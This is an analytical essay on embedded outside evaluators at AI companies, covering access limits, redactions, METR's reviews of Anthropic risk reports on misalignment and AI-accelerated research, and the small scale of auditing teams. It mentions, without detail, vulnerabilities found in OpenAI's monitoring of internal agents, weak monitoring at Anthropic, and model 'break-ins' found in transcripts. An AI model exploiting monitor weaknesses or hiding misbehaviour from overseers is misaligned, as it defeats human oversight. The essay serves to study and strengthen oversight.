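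Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If other employees approach them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

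These limits remove much of the benefit of working inside the company. An examiner often learns what to ask for from a casual remark, and an employee with a worry is less likely to share it if the company will hear about the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A company also has good reasons to protect its most sensitive models from theft. If the limits loosen after the pilots, that will suggest they came partly from caution about a new arrangement.

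### Publishing findings and stopping a model

Bank examiners keep their findings confidential, but their agencies can order a bank to change and penalize it if it refuses. The published terms for embedded AI assessors give them no power to stop a training run or a release, so their influence depends mostly on what they can tell the public. Redactions therefore matter more in AI than they would in banking.

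Apollo will publish two reports from its pilot. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits on what it can publish as essential to the agreement.

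Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a large gap because outsiders know least about those models. But its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes directly to that committee. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. An alarming finding could lead to a delay, but people within OpenAI's structure would make that decision.

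OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay can give engineers time to fix a flaw before criminals learn of it, and curl's maintainers delay disclosing vulnerabilities for this reason. But a delay could also push an awkward finding past a launch or into a week crowded with other news. A fixed maximum, such as 30 days, would give engineers time to fix the flaw without leaving the publication date to the company.

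### What METR could see

METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk several times in 2026, with different levels of access. One of the earlier reviews shows how much evaluators can find without working inside the company. Anthropic's February risk report argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May, but it found the report's own evidence inadequate and relied largely on evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in question. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

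The October review concerned *misalignment*, the danger that models pursue aims their developer doesn't intend. The reviewers used the internal version of Anthropic's August report, before METR's new access terms applied. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

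For the two documents it published on 5 November, METR had much deeper access. Its team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main question was how much AI was speeding up AI development.

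In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

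An outsider reading "not yet by a factor of 2" would not have known how close the number was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public report's wording was therefore more reassuring than the evidence behind it. METR could have found this particular difference without working inside the company, by comparing the two versions.

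Being on site helped METR more with its own estimate, which drew on data that no report contained. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

Examiners on a short visit can also find faults that a company can fix right away. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified the patches.

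### What the redactions withheld

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing research down. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster.

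One published measurement, an index of benchmark scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. METR puts the plausible range at 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader with only this index can't tell whether the pace rose slightly or nearly tripled. The conclusion that the factor is about two therefore rests partly on trust in METR's judgment of evidence that outsiders can't check.

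A committee of the British House of Commons tried to check METR's work and asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A second evaluator could read the full version under the same duty of secrecy and publish only whether it agreed with METR. That would expose fewer secrets than giving the report to a parliament, and readers would no longer depend on one team.

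Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but didn't redact a word of it. By November it had lost the veto, yet it cut most of the key evidence from that month's assessment, probably because the assessment contained far more that a competitor could use. Knowing that an examiner has the formal right to publish therefore does little to help readers predict how much evidence they will get. METR's right to disclose that redactions affected its findings was at least as valuable as the right to publish, because it kept readers from mistaking a heavily cut report for a complete one.

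Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving its models. Bot Mutiny notes that this happened midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, so it wasn't a reaction to an unwelcome result. Still, a bank can't remove a subject from its examiners' review like this.

### How much a small team can cover

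METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 working hours. Anthropic's search for break-ins covered 481 million transcripts. If the METR team had spent all of that time reading those transcripts at one a minute, it would have read 66,000, or one in 7,300. The team would have read only one in 140 even if it had limited itself to the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first scan flagged.

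A random sample of that size would probably still reveal recurring misbehavior. If a model misbehaved in one transcript in 10,000, the sample would contain between six and seven cases on average, and the chance that it contained none would be about one in 700. METR instead used its time on one large question and left most of the company's work unexamined, which is probably the best so few people can do.

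AI can read the rest, though the evaluators then have to trust it. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. If Claude helps to check Claude, both could miss the same problems. Evaluators could test for this by having people, or another developer's model within a secure system, read a random sample.

Gyges estimates that METR has about 35 staff, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and doubts that more than a small fraction of the 35 evaluate models. METR is also planning two assessments at OpenAI and investigating the Claude break-ins. As with the Federal Reserve's hours, assigning more people to one company would leave fewer for the others.

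The small pool makes rotation difficult too. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of them. One member of the November team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw, and that METR's access depends on Anthropic's goodwill. METR itself notes that it could lose access if it criticizes redactions.

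Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight. METR published criticism of Anthropic in May, October and November, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do. But the published criticism can't show whether METR softened anything. A regulator could find out by sending different organizations to examine the same claim in turn, as federal and state examiners do at banks. Apollo and METR are already studying related questions at OpenAI, so a first comparison would be possible if some of their tests overlapped.

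Outside readers can also lead a company to examine itself more closely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company began searching all 481 million transcripts, a job far too large for the evaluators, only after work on files for METR had turned up the fourth break-in.
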